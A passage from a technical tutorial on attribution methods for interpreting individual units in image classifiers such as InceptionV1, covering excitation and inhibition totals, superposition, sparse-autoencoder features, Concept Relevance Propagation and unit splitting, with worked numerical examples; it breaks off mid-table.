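These totals are most useful if their sum tracks the target across images. The bias terms described earlier can prevent this, because the error they cause varies between images. Suppose a middle unit computes $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 2)$ and the target is $3m$. At $h = 3$ the target is 3, but the attribution to $h$ is 9. At $h = 4$ they are 6 and 12. The attribution is too large by 6 both times, and a constant error would not affect the tracking. But at $h = 1$ the middle unit outputs 0, so the target and the attribution are both 0 and there is no error. The error therefore changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off. An attribution to pixels passes through every ReLU in the network, and batch normalisation adds more large biases.

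A unit's pre-activation is exactly the weighted sum of the activations in the layer directly beneath it, plus a constant, so no test is necessary between those two layers. Channel 379 comes close to this case, but the network passes mixed3a through a small 1 × 1 convolution with its own ReLU before applying the 5 × 5 filter. For a unit many layers above the source layer, the match between summed attribution and pre-activation needs checking, which is easy to do by plotting one against the other for all the collected images.

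Even a good match would not show that the individual attributions are right. Adding 50 to one channel's attribution and subtracting 50 from another's leaves the sum unchanged but changes both the excitation and inhibition totals.

### Channel 379

The two totals sort images in a way that the activation alone can't. An image may excite a unit of channel 379, inhibit it, do neither, or do both. If it does both, the excitation and inhibition may come from different places or from the same place. With invented numbers, and leaving out the bias, the cases look like this:

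| Evidence in the image | Excitation | Inhibition | Sum | The two maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excites | 12 | −1 | 11 | Positive map bright |
| Inhibits | 1 | −12 | −11 | Negative map bright |
| Neither | 1 | −1 | 0 | Both faint |
| Both, in different places | 12 | −12 | 0 | Bright in separate regions |
| Both, in the same place | 12 | −12 | 0 | Bright in one shared region |

The last three rows have the same sum, and the unit is inactive in all of them. A featureless wall could produce the third row. The fourth could come from a photograph with a curve in the unit's preferred orientation on one side of the receptive field and an opposing curve on the other. In the fifth, different mixed3a channels respond to the same small region and have opposite effects on the unit.

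The earlier study of this channel sorted images by pre-activation, which puts the wall and the photograph with two curves in the same bin. Someone who sampled a few images from that bin could easily conclude that nothing in those images affects the unit.

Hamblin and colleagues split a single image into an excitatory and an inhibitory component, using a visualisation called "+/− attribution inversion". The maps show where the opposing evidence is, and the inversions help a viewer see what it looks like.

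### Why tense images reveal more about inhibition

To study what inhibits a unit, we can't simply look for the images with the lowest activations after the ReLU, because every image that doesn't activate the unit has a value of zero. Pre-activations can rank these images, but later layers never receive those values.

In one photograph, a unit has an excitation of 20 and an inhibition of −520, which gives a pre-activation of −500. In another, it has 300 and −310, which gives −10. Halving the inhibition in the first photograph brings the pre-activation to −240, and the unit stays silent. Halving it in the second brings the pre-activation to 145, and the unit fires. The inhibition therefore determines whether later layers receive a signal in the second photograph but not in the first. The difference between −240 and −500 also has no direct effect on training, since a silent ReLU passes back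 no gradient.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that standard interpretability tools are poorly suited to studying inhibition because the ReLU is asymmetric, and they propose studying maximally tense images instead. Such an image contains both the evidence that would have made the unit fire and the evidence that stopped it. For a curve detector, it might show which near-miss shapes the network has learned to reject.

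The images with the lowest pre-activations are still useful. For channel 379, they helped identify curves in the wrong orientation as a real part of how the channel works. But an image with a strongly negative pre-activation doesn't show what would have happened without the inhibitor, and the strongest inhibitors may rarely appear together with anything that excites the unit. A collection of records should therefore include images with large values of both $S^+$ and $|S^-|$. One simple method ranks images by the smaller of the two values, which is 20 for the first photograph above and 300 for the second.

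### An atlas of attributions

Individual tense images show particular conflicts, but a channel may have many. Hamblin and colleagues build an attribution atlas to show the whole range of ways that images excite or inhibit a chosen feature.

The activation atlas described earlier uses activation vectors, which reflect everything the layer detected at a position. An attribution vector weights each detector by its effect on the chosen feature. Two photographs have similar attribution vectors if they drive the feature through the same channels, even if the rest of their content differs. Photographs that activate the feature equally can still have quite different attribution vectors. Attribution vectors are therefore a good basis for separating the causes of a polysemantic unit's activity.

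Including only images with large attributions would make such an atlas clearer, but it would drop weak cases, such as the imperfect curves that activate channel 379 slightly. Ranking images by the net sum $S$ would also discard the tense images, because their two totals cancel, whereas ranking by $S^+ + |S^-|$ would keep them.

### When unrelated features cancel

When the excitation and inhibition totals are both large, the image may contain competing evidence, but Hamblin and colleagues show that superposition produces the same pattern. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has channels, so each feature is a combination of channels and each channel contributes to several features. Features irrelevant to the target can then produce large attributions that cancel.

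A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a layer has four channels, A to D, and represents six features, each by switching on a different pair of channels. An ear activates A and C, grass activates B and D, and a wheel activates A and B. The next layer contains a unit with weights 3, −3, 3 and −3, which respond to ears and against grass. The attributions for three photographs are:

| Photograph | A | B | C | D | Excitation | Inhibition | Sum |
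|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear at strength 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Wheel at strength 4 | 12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |
| Ear and grass, both at strength 2 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The wheel and the combination of ear and grass have identical totals, but the wheel is irrelevant to this unit. It activates channel A only because wheels and ears share that channel, and the negative weight on B cancels the unwanted signal. Removing the wheel would leave the unit at 0, so it would be a mistake to call the wheel both exciting and inhibiting. By contrast, removing the grass from the third photograph would raise the unit to 12.

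The example also suggests that tense images deserve the most suspicion when their positive and negative attributions overlap. One object in superposition tends to produce both at the same position, which looks like excitation and inhibition in the same place. If the two maps are bright over separate objects, the conflict is more likely to be real, although the image could still contain two unrelated objects. Removing one region at a time would show whether the conflict is real in that photograph.

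The sum is correct in all three rows, but the division into excitation and inhibition is misleading because it depends on which parts we choose. Channels are convenient parts because the software already stores them, but they may not be the network's units of meaning.

### Attribution through sparse features

If the layer's features are combinations of channels, we can try to recover those combinations and attribute to them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder described earlier. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes its reconstruction of an activation vector $h$ as $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its activation and $b$ is a constant vector. If $e$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce and $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to $h$, multiplying everything by $g$ gives

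$$
h\cdot g = b\cdot g + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i\cdot g) + e\cdot g
$$

The left side is the summed attribution over channels, and $f_i\,(d_i\cdot g)$ is the attribution to feature $i$. In the example, the wheel's direction is (1, 1, 0, 0), so its product with the weights is 3 − 3 = 0 and its attribution is 4 × 0 = 0. The ear gets 2 × 6 = 12 and the grass gets 2 × (−6) = −12. This removes the false conflict at the wheel but keeps the real one between the ear and the grass.

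In the same example, if the pair C and D stands for sky, a wheel and sky at strength 2 switch on all four channels equally, just as an ear and grass do. A dictionary (the set of learned directions) could choose either pair of features. The sum would be 0 either way, but only one description would have a strong conflict. Real layers have hundreds of channels, so exact collisions like this should be much rarer, but sparsity alone doesn't guarantee that the dictionary finds the features the network uses.

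Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, including the part of mixed3b that contains channel 379. The autoencoders recovered the known curve detectors and found others at orientations that no single channel covered. They also split some polysemantic channels. For example, they split channel 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature's maximum activation fell and the other two features' maximum activations rose. This supports the suspicion that the mixed feature was an artefact of the autoencoder.

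Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic survey, and the paper identifies features without computing attributions through them. Its dictionaries would also need extending to explain channel 379, which takes its input from mixed3a. GoogLeNet divides such layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton trained the mixed3a autoencoder only on the 3 × 3 branch, which supplies 128 of the 256 channels. The other half of the unit's input would have no dictionary. In later experiments on the whole of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, from 2025, also reports examples of superposition across layers, in which case any single layer's dictionary would miss part of a feature.

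Each sparse feature also needs its own interpretation, and the places where it is most active can suggest the wrong one. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) attributes a feature's activation to image patches. It reports that a "roaring face" feature in a vision transformer depends on eyes and a nose appearing together, not just on an open mouth. A feature should be labeled using an attribution map like this before it is used to explain another unit.

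### Concepts in one layer and concepts in the next

Kim and colleagues use dictionary features to attribute concepts in one layer of ResNet-50 to concepts in an earlier layer. They approximate the earlier layer's activations as a combination of concept vectors, run the approximation forward to the later layer, and measure how well the result aligns with a concept vector there. They then compute each earlier concept's contribution to the later one by applying integrated gradients to the combination's coefficients, from zero to their actual values.

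To compare attribution methods, they removed or inserted the earlier concepts in order of estimated importance and tracked the alignment on 100 ImageNet images. The alignment fell fastest under removal and rose fastest under insertion when integrated gradients set the order. Sometimes, inserting only the concepts with positive attributions raised the alignment above its original level, and restoring the negative ones lowered it again. This is direct evidence that some concepts inhibit others, because it comes from changing the layer and not just from the sign of an estimate.

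Alignment here means cosine similarity, which depends on the vectors' directions but not their magnitudes. If every number in the later vector doubled, each unit's activation would double but the alignment would stay the same. A study of one hidden unit should keep the same decomposition but use the unit's pre-activation as the target.

There is less agreement on which dictionary to use. Kim and colleagues measured reconstruction error relative to the size of the original vector, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1. Their sparse autoencoders scored between 1.25 and 1.90 in six of the eight layers they list, and about 0.5 in the two layers from the final stage. Bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the activation vectors into clusters and uses the cluster averages as concepts, scored between 0.37 and 0.69 throughout, so they adopted it.

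A score worse than that of an empty reconstruction suggests that the autoencoders were badly fitted, more than that sparse features are limited. The comparison also somewhat favoured k-means, because its coefficients were fitted separately to each activation vector, while the autoencoder computed its coefficients in a single pass. The results are still a reason to record the term $e\cdot g$, because the named features don't explain the unit if this term is as large as their attributions.

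A feature that marks important evidence may still have little effect on the prediction by itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the final feature stage of an aircraft classifier. Blurring the regions picked out by selected features lowered the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur included neighbouring patches. Suppressing the features directly had much smaller effects and never changed the final prediction. Blurring a wing removes every feature that the wing supports, including those that remain when only one feature is suppressed. A large effect from blurring a region is therefore not evidence that the feature used to find it was responsible.

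### Networks in which the contributions add up

Another response is to build the dictionary into the classifier, so that no reconstruction error or bias is left over. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this with two changes. They place a sparse autoencoder in the middle of the network and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers. They also replace the ordinary layers with B-cos layers, which have no biases and multiply the weighted sum by a measure of how well the input matches the weights:

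$$
f(x) = (\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(\hat w, x)\rvert^{B-1}
$$

where $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1 and $B$ controls how strongly a poor match lowers the output. For any given image, this equals a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the image. Chaining such layers gives another weighted sum. The contributions of the features therefore add up to the logit, and the contributions of the pixels add up to each feature's activation, summed over positions. In their example, a feature for the colour yellow supplies 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" logit.

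Contributions that add up exactly to the output don't necessarily predict how much the output changes when we remove an input. With $B = 2$, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 4 and 3, the weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608 and each input contributes 2.304. If we set the first input to zero, the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output becomes 1.92, a drop of 2.688. The drop is larger than the first input's contribution because removing the input also makes the remaining input less aligned with the weights, an effect that a fixed share of the output can't include.

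Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report competitive accuracy on ImageNet, so the design is an option for anyone training a new classifier. It can't explain a unit in an existing GoogLeNet, because it changes the network whose units we want to understand.

### Features with more than one dimension

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature is a single direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that this assumption breaks up the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Individual channels cover the range of orientations with gaps. Sparse features fill most of the gaps, but each still covers only a narrow slice of what may be one continuous quantity. *Structuring Sparsity* instead groups directions into blocks that switch on or off together. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation, and the position within the block encoded the orientation. The block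 had 16 dimensions, but three periodic patterns accounted for 89 per cent of its variation.

On synthetic data made by adding together curved shapes such as circles and spheres, the block methods recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of the individual shapes, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data matched the block methods' assumptions by construction, so this result shows that single directions capture features poorly when those features are curved, but not how often a trained network has curved features. The result for curves in InceptionV1 is better evidence on that question, though it concerns one family of features.

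Blocks matter for attribution because a continuous feature can also create false conflicts. Suppose the block for curves contributes the vector (3, −2) to a layer, and the gradient of a later unit in those two directions is (2, 3). The separate attributions are 6 and −6, which sum to zero, so to a first approximation the curve at this orientation has no effect on the unit. The apparent strong excitation and inhibition come from the choice of axes within the block, which is arbitrary. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along (3, −2), both attributions are zero.

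Giving the whole block a single attribution, the dot product of its contribution with the gradient, fixes this. This attribution is 0 here regardless of which axes are used. Plotting it against the curve's orientation would show which orientations raise the unit's activation and which lower it.

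## Combining samples and maps into an explanation

A full record for one unit contains its activation, its class attribution and its unit map. The activation and attribution affect which claims the map can support, so we should read them first.

### Reading the activation with the class attribution

We should define "strong" and "near zero" before looking at any results. For example, we could call an activation strong if it is in the top 1 per cent of the channel's values over a random sample, and weak if it is positive but below the median of the channel's positive values. A class attribution is near zero if it is small compared with the gap between the two highest logits. If that gap is 4, an attribution of 0.05 is near zero and an attribution of 1 is not.

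| Activation | Class attribution | What we may say | What we may not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Positive | The regions in the unit map drove the unit, and by our estimate its firing raised the logit. | The network needed this unit to choose the class. |
| Strong | Near zero | The regions drove the unit, but by our estimate its firing hardly affected this logit. | The unit does nothing. It may affect other classes, or its effect on this one may have saturated. |
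| Strong | Negative | The regions drove the unit, and by our estimate its firing lowered the logit. | The regions count against the class. They may support it through other units. |
| Weak | Positive | The regions produced a small response, and by our estimate it raised the logit. | The photograph contains what the channel responds to most strongly. |
| Weak | Near zero | By our estimate, the unit played little part in this logit. | Nothing in the photograph affects the unit. Something may be suppressing it. |
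| Weak | Negative | The regions produced a small response, and by our estimate it lowered the logit. | The channel generally opposes this class. |

An inactive unit doesn't belong in the table, since its class attribution is always zero.

Someone who looked only at activations might merge channels that play different roles, so we need attributions as well. Achtibat and colleagues found that channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 in a late layer of a VGG-16 network all respond to buttons or keys and have partly similar heatmaps. In a photograph of a remote control, channels 7 and 94, which respond to round buttons, had positive attributions to "remote control". Channel 357, which responds to the layout of a computer keyboard, had a negative attribution, and channel 446 had none, although it was active. In a photograph of a laptop, the signs for "laptop computer" were nearly the opposite. Channel 446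 did matter for "typewriter keyboard".

A weak activation can have as large a class attribution as a strong one. An activation of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 contributes 2 to the logit, and so does an activation of 5 with a gradient of 0.4. Other things being equal, the estimate is more reliable for the weak activation, because it assumes the gradient stays constant as the activation goes to zero, and a weak activation is already closer to zero. But the weak activation is less typical of the channel, so its unit map is a poor guide to what the channel usually detects.

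### Writing the claim

A claim about a unit should let someone else repeat the measurement. This template covers what they would need:

> Channel [number] of [layer], at [position], had an activation of [value] on [images and how we sampled them]. According to [method] with [baseline], [regions] raised its activation and [regions] lowered it. The unit contributed about [value] to the [class] logit, according to [method] with [baseline].

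An invented example for a set of photographs might read: "We randomly drew 50 held-out photographs in which channel 76 of mixed4d exceeded 5 and examined the channel's most active unit in each. A drooping ear made the largest positive contribution to the unit's pre-activation in 43 of them, according to integrated gradients with both a black and a blurred baseline. In those 43, the unit contributed between 0.4 and 1.9 to the 'Labrador retriever' logit, as measured by gradient times activation with a baseline of zero activation."

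The template has two places for a baseline because the unit map compares the photograph with a baseline image, while the class attribution uses a baseline value of the unit. The count of 43 out of 50 also matters, since a few well-chosen maps can make almost any description look right.

A region can raise a unit that supports a class without supporting the class overall, because the region may also affect other units. Suppose an ear raises a unit, and the ear's contribution to the dog logit through that unit is 3. If the ear also activates another unit that lowers the logit by 5, its total contribution is −2. The ear therefore counts against "dog" even though it raised a unit that supported "dog". Determining whether a region supports a class requires the logit map or a test on the image.

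Describing the regions in words takes some judgement, which some methods try to automate. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) select the six units with the highest class attributions, using integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros. They generate a synthetic image that activates all six, then use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the best-fitting phrases. For a photograph of a cat, this gave "whisker spots", while an earlier method that used the features of the whole image gave "cushions". The candidate phrases come from language models that were told the predicted class, so most of them will sound plausible for a cat. The phrase also describes the synthetic image, so it does not locate anything in the photograph. A unit map would still be needed to show that the units responded to the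 whiskers.

### Conditional maps for a unit and for a channel

In the three-region example, the conditional map of $u$ was its unit map multiplied by 2. The same holds for any single unit. Let $h$ be the unit's activation, $x_i$ a pixel and $z_c$ the class logit. With gradient times input, the unit map is $U_i = x_i\,\partial h/\partial x_i$. If we block every path that bypasses the unit, the chain rule gives the conditional map as

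$$
C_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = g\,U_i,
\qquad g = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h}
$$

The factor $g$ is the same for every pixel, so the conditional map has the same regions as the unit map, in the same proportions, unless $g$ is zero and the conditional map is blank. When $g$ is positive and a display scales both maps to the same maximum, they look identical. Showing them side by side as two pieces of evidence would count the same evidence twice.

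Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result if the same rules apply below the unit, because doubling the relevance at the unit doubles it at every pixel. Path methods such as conductance can differ, because $g$ may change between the baseline and the photograph. For example, an ear might raise the unit early on the path, before the logit responds to the unit, and an eye might raise it later, when the logit does respond. The unit map from integrated gradients then shows both the ear and the eye, while the conductance map shows only the eye.

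For a whole channel, each position $p$ has its own gradient $g_p$ and its own unit map $U_{i,p}$, so

$$
C_i = \sum_p g_p\,U_{i,p}
$$

Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at both positions A and B. The logit's gradient is 2 at A and −1 at B.

| Region | Contribution to unit at A | Contribution to unit at B | Sum of unit maps | Conditional map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
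| Forehead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Right ear | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The forehead did as much as the left ear to activate the channel, but it is missing from the conditional map because its effects on the logit cancel. The conditional map correctly shows how the channel's contribution of 4 to the logit is spread over the regions, but it does not show what activated the channel; the unit maps do.

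### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues' masking method, described earlier, is called Concept Relevance Propagation. It starts with relevance at one class logit and sets the relevance of every unwanted channel to zero at the layer of interest. In the notation of Achtibat and colleagues, slightly simplified, the relevance that unit $j$ passes to its input $i$ is

$$
R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j
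$$

where $z_{ij}/z_j$ is input $i$'s share of the contributions to unit $j$, as in ordinary relevance propagation. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for units in the chosen channels and 0 for all others. Layers without a chosen channel have no mask. Below the masked layer, the relevance continues to the pixels, and the values in the resulting map add up to the relevance of the chosen channels, provided that the rules preserve totals.

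For example, suppose a layer's three channels have relevances of 5, 2 and −1 to "dog". Keeping only the second channel's relevance gives a map that adds up to 2. Repeating the pass for the other two gives maps that add up to 5 and −1, and adding the three maps gives the ordinary map for "dog". Each map takes about as long to compute as one backward pass.

We can then add up each channel's map over a chosen region to see which channels mattered there. In the photograph of the northern flicker described earlier, the channel for red spots was the second most relevant at a red stripe in the tail feathers and was also important at the head.

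Masks in two layers select paths that run through both a channel and one of its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues used this to analyse a VGG-16 channel that they labelled "animal on branch". In a photograph of a bee-eater, the lower-layer channels that contributed most were for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. A similar analysis would be useful for a unit whose label combines two things, because it can show whether both contributed to its activation in a given photograph.

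Concept Relevance Propagation has the same weaknesses as the rules it uses, so with the z⁺ rule the maps for two channels in a deep layer could still converge.

### Choosing reference images by relevance

People usually interpret a channel by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose instead choosing the images in which the channel has the highest relevance to a class, a method they call Relevance Maximization. They score each image by either the sum or the maximum of the channel's relevance over all positions.

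The two choices can give different images because even a very strong activation may have no effect on a later unit. Suppose channels $a$ and $b$ feed a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. One photograph has $a = 9$ and $b = 10$, so the unit outputs 0 and $a$ has no effect through it. Another has $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, so the unit outputs 3. The first photograph better shows what activates $a$, while the second better shows how the network uses it.

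Achtibat and colleagues compared average activation with average relevance across the units of one channel in an intermediate ResNet layer and found a correlation of only 0.11. For one strongly active unit, the correlation across images was 0.55. These examples come from one layer, but they fit the low correlation between activation and importance that Dhamdhere and colleagues measured.

In a more practical example, a photograph of a safe had a watermark across the middle. The map for "safe" highlighted the watermark, and the most relevant channels there included channel 361. The images that activated these channels most strongly suggested that they responded to white strokes in general. The images in which the channels were most relevant showed that the network mainly used them for white strokes in written characters.

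Achtibat and colleagues then looked for other classes in which channel 361 was relevant. They found similar watermarks, some hard to see, in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The channel also had legitimate uses, such as helping to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. When the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, the changes in confidence suggested that these channels helped the network predict the class "safe" but were not decisive.

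Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people. They trained two classifiers, only one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had affected the prediction. Each of the five explanation methods had 25 participants. Those who saw conditional maps with reference images recognised the border's influence in 89 per cent of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73 per cent. The next best method, Grad-CAM, had rates of 75 and 53 per cent. Since participants saw the maps and reference images together, we can't tell from these results how much choosing the images by relevance contributed.

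Choosing images by relevance introduces its own bias. The images with the highest relevance to "safe" will mostly be photographs of safes, so a channel can look more specific to the class than it is. They also leave out every image in which the channel fires without affecting the class score. Sampling the channel's whole range of activations, as described earlier, is a better way to find out what it detects. Images chosen by relevance can then show which of those things the network uses for a class.

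### Averaging over many samples

A claim about a channel needs many records, and averaging is the obvious way to summarise them. The class attribution should be computed for each record before averaging, because multiplying the average activation by the average gradient can give the wrong sign. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 and a gradient of −1 in one photograph, and an activation of 1 and a gradient of 3 in another. The class attributions are −4 and 3, which average −0.5, but the average activation, 2.5, multiplied by the average gradient, 1, is 2.5.

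Two quite different channels can have the same average attribution. One may contribute 1 to the logit in every photograph, while the other contributes 10 in one photograph out of ten and nothing in the rest. Reporting the share of positive attributions and a few percentiles would distinguish them.

Unit maps are harder to average because the evidence appears in a different place in each photograph. We can crop each map to the unit's receptive field, centred on the unit's position, and then average the crops. This works reasonably well for a channel that detects a small pattern at a fixed place in its receptive field. If a channel detects an ear anywhere in the field and at any angle, the average will be blurred, and it's better to count how many maps highlight an ear.

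*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* averages groups of similar activation vectors. An algorithm places the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones are usually close together, and a grid divides the map into cells. Each cell shows a synthetic image made from its average activation vector and a class label based on its average attribution vector. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in the averages. They also tried clustering the vectors directly, with k-means and other algorithms, but judged the resulting images worse and less interpretable. This favors the grid for browsing, but it doesn't show that the cells group the activations more accurately than clusters do.

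Grouping also works within a single photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses matrix factorisation to combine channels and positions that vary together into a few groups. Groups from factorising the activations describe what the network detected, and those from factorising the attributions describe what caused the output. The groups fit only that photograph, so they can't serve as categories for a larger sample.

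### Filtering an atlas by class

To study one class, Carter and colleagues set the transparency of each atlas cell by its attribution to that class. For "fireboat", the middle layer mixed4d has separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The window cluster is also strong for "streetcar", so it can't distinguish the two classes. They differ in their surroundings, with water supporting "fireboat" and buildings supporting "streetcar". The researchers chose these clusters by hand, and similar comparisons are possible for any two classes.

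They also build class activation atlases, which leave out the activations that don't pass a filter. Filtering by rank keeps an activation only if the chosen class has its highest attribution. Filtering by magnitude keeps it if its attribution to the class is large enough, even if another class has a higher one. With invented numbers and a magnitude threshold of 1, the filters for "fireboat" would work like this:

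| Activation | Attribution to "fireboat" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept by rank | Kept by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cannon | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Windows | 2 | 3 ("streetcar") | No | Yes |
| Faint haze | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes | No |

Filtering by rank clearly shows what is most specific to a class, but it includes weak background activations and misses features shared between classes. In the atlas for "snorkel", it would leave out fish that contribute more to another class, although fish often appear with snorkellers. Filtering by magnitude is therefore safer for finding unexpected evidence.

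To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues arrange activations by the difference between their attributions to each class. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found a round, shiny, metallic feature on the "scuba diver" side that also had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They suspect that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Later tests, which added small pictures to photographs, gave some support to guesses of this kind.

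The activations in a class atlas come from the whole sample of photographs, not just those of the class, so a window activation in the "fireboat" atlas may come from a photograph of a house. The atlas can therefore suggest what would support "fireboat", but finding out what supported it in photographs of fireboats requires sampling those photographs separately.

### Splitting a polysemantic unit

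If a unit responds to both dogs and mazes, averaging its records will mix two unrelated explanations. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate them by assuming that each feature reaches the unit through different channels in the layer below. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each image, attribute the unit's activation to the layer below, using gradient times activation.
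3. Group the resulting attribution vectors with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit, and assign any new image to the cluster with the nearest centre.

As in the attribution atlas, the attributions leave out anything that doesn't affect the unit. For example, if a unit adds a fur channel and a line channel, each with a weight of 1, but has a weight of 0 for a water channel, the attributions leave out the water.

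| Photograph | Activations (fur, line, water) | Attributions (fur, line, water) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in a field | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Dog by the sea | 4, 0, 6 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Maze in a garden | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Maze by a lake | 0, 4, 6 | 0, 4, 0 |

With two clusters, k-means on the activations would separate the photographs with water from those without, because water makes the largest difference. It separates the dogs from the mazes when run on the attributions instead.

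Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers. In ResNet-50, it separated lipstick from boars in one unit and printed letters from orcas in another. A few hundred of the layer's 2,048 units seemed clearly polysemantic, and most of the others responded to one thing or several related things.

To measure how well the clusters were separated, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and compared the crops using CLIP. Crops should be more similar within a cluster than between clusters. By this measure, attributions produced better clusters than activations in all three networks, and nearly as good as those made by clustering the crops themselves with DINOv2, another image model. In one unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon, the activations differed greatly between images just because some contained boats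 or aeroplanes.

The comparison may slightly favour attributions, because the method for cropping the images also uses attributions for the unit. CLIP is also an imperfect measure for this comparison. It separated toy windmills from dogs, although one unit appeared to respond to triangular shapes in both the windmills and the dogs' ears.

The method can also produce the wrong clusters. K-means always returns the number of clusters we ask for, so if we ask for two, it will split a unit with one feature and merge two of the features in a unit with three. In one unit, many of the top images were photographs of lacewings, and their attributions were so similar that they formed one cluster while all the other images went into the second. Running the method on samples from the whole range of activations, instead of the top 100 images, might reveal features that activate the unit weakly, though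 Dreyer and colleagues did not test this.

Once the clusters make sense, each one needs its own claim, with its own unit maps and class attributions. The unit might support "killer whale" in the orca images and "book jacket" in the images of letters, so an average over both clusters would describe neither.

### Selecting units with error control

With hundreds of channels in a layer, some will appear relevant to a class by chance, and their maps may look convincing. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (October 2026) addresses this problem for the DNA network mentioned earlier, which predicts how accessible each stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types. Its method groups the units of a layer into a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. It then tests whether each group adds information about differences between the measured outcomes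 beyond what the rest of the layer provides.

Testing starts with the whole layer and moves down to smaller groups only where there is a finding. A group of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$ units counts as a finding only if its p-value is at most $\alpha |C|/M$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 32 units, the p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer and at most about 0.0016 for a single unit. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of one or more false findings in the tree is at most 5 per cent. On the DNA network, with stricter levels, the method selected 112 of 352 units.

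The researchers then compute conditional maps to see which DNA patterns the selected units detect. They claim error control for the choice of units but not for these maps, which they call descriptive because the maps cover only selected units and summarise only the inputs with the highest relevance.

A simulation in the paper shows that a clean map is not enough to identify an informative unit. The simulation included "shortcut" units, which the network used although their patterns had no effect on the measured outcomes. In the run shown in the paper, ranking units by relevance selected eight, five of which were shortcuts. Their maps were as clean as those of the other units. The hierarchical test selected exactly the eight units that were both informative and used by the network.

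The ranking was still accurate about the network, because the shortcut units did affect its output. A class attribution concerns the network's own logit, so a claim that a shortcut unit raised the logit can be true even if the unit fails the test. Conversely, a watermark detector might pass the test on ImageNet, where watermarks appear with certain classes, but be useless on other photographs.

The method should also work for image classifiers in principle, but the paper evaluates it only on DNA. A simpler precaution for a study of images is to choose the units and describe them using one set of photographs, then count how many of their maps for a second set fit those descriptions.

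## Units that respond to what is absent

Suppose a unit's pre-activation is 2 × fur − 3 × stripes, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The images that activate this unit most strongly all contain fur and no stripes, because an image with both has a pre-activation of −1. Every unit map computed on these images gives fur an attribution of 2 and stripes an attribution of 0. Collecting more such images doesn't help, because selecting for strong activations removes the images that would reveal the effect of stripes. This differs from the three-region example, where the indoor photograph lacked grass by chance.

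*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. But Hesse and colleagues point out that including these weaker activations isn't enough if we record them after the ReLU, which hides inhibition.

### The definition and the mechanism

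Hesse and colleagues define an encoded absence by comparing two versions of an image $x$. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent, with the rest of the image unchanged. Unit $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in the context of $x$ if

$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

where $f_j$ is the unit's activation. A concept is any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way, so it doesn't need a name. The definition also has no minimum size, so a concept that lowers the unit by 0.001 qualifies.

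In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain that an earlier unit with a negative weight inhibits the later unit when it fires. A negative weight alone can't encode an absence after a ReLU, though, because the later unit also needs a source of positive input that the concept can reduce:

| Unit | Stripes absent | Stripes present |
|---|---|---|
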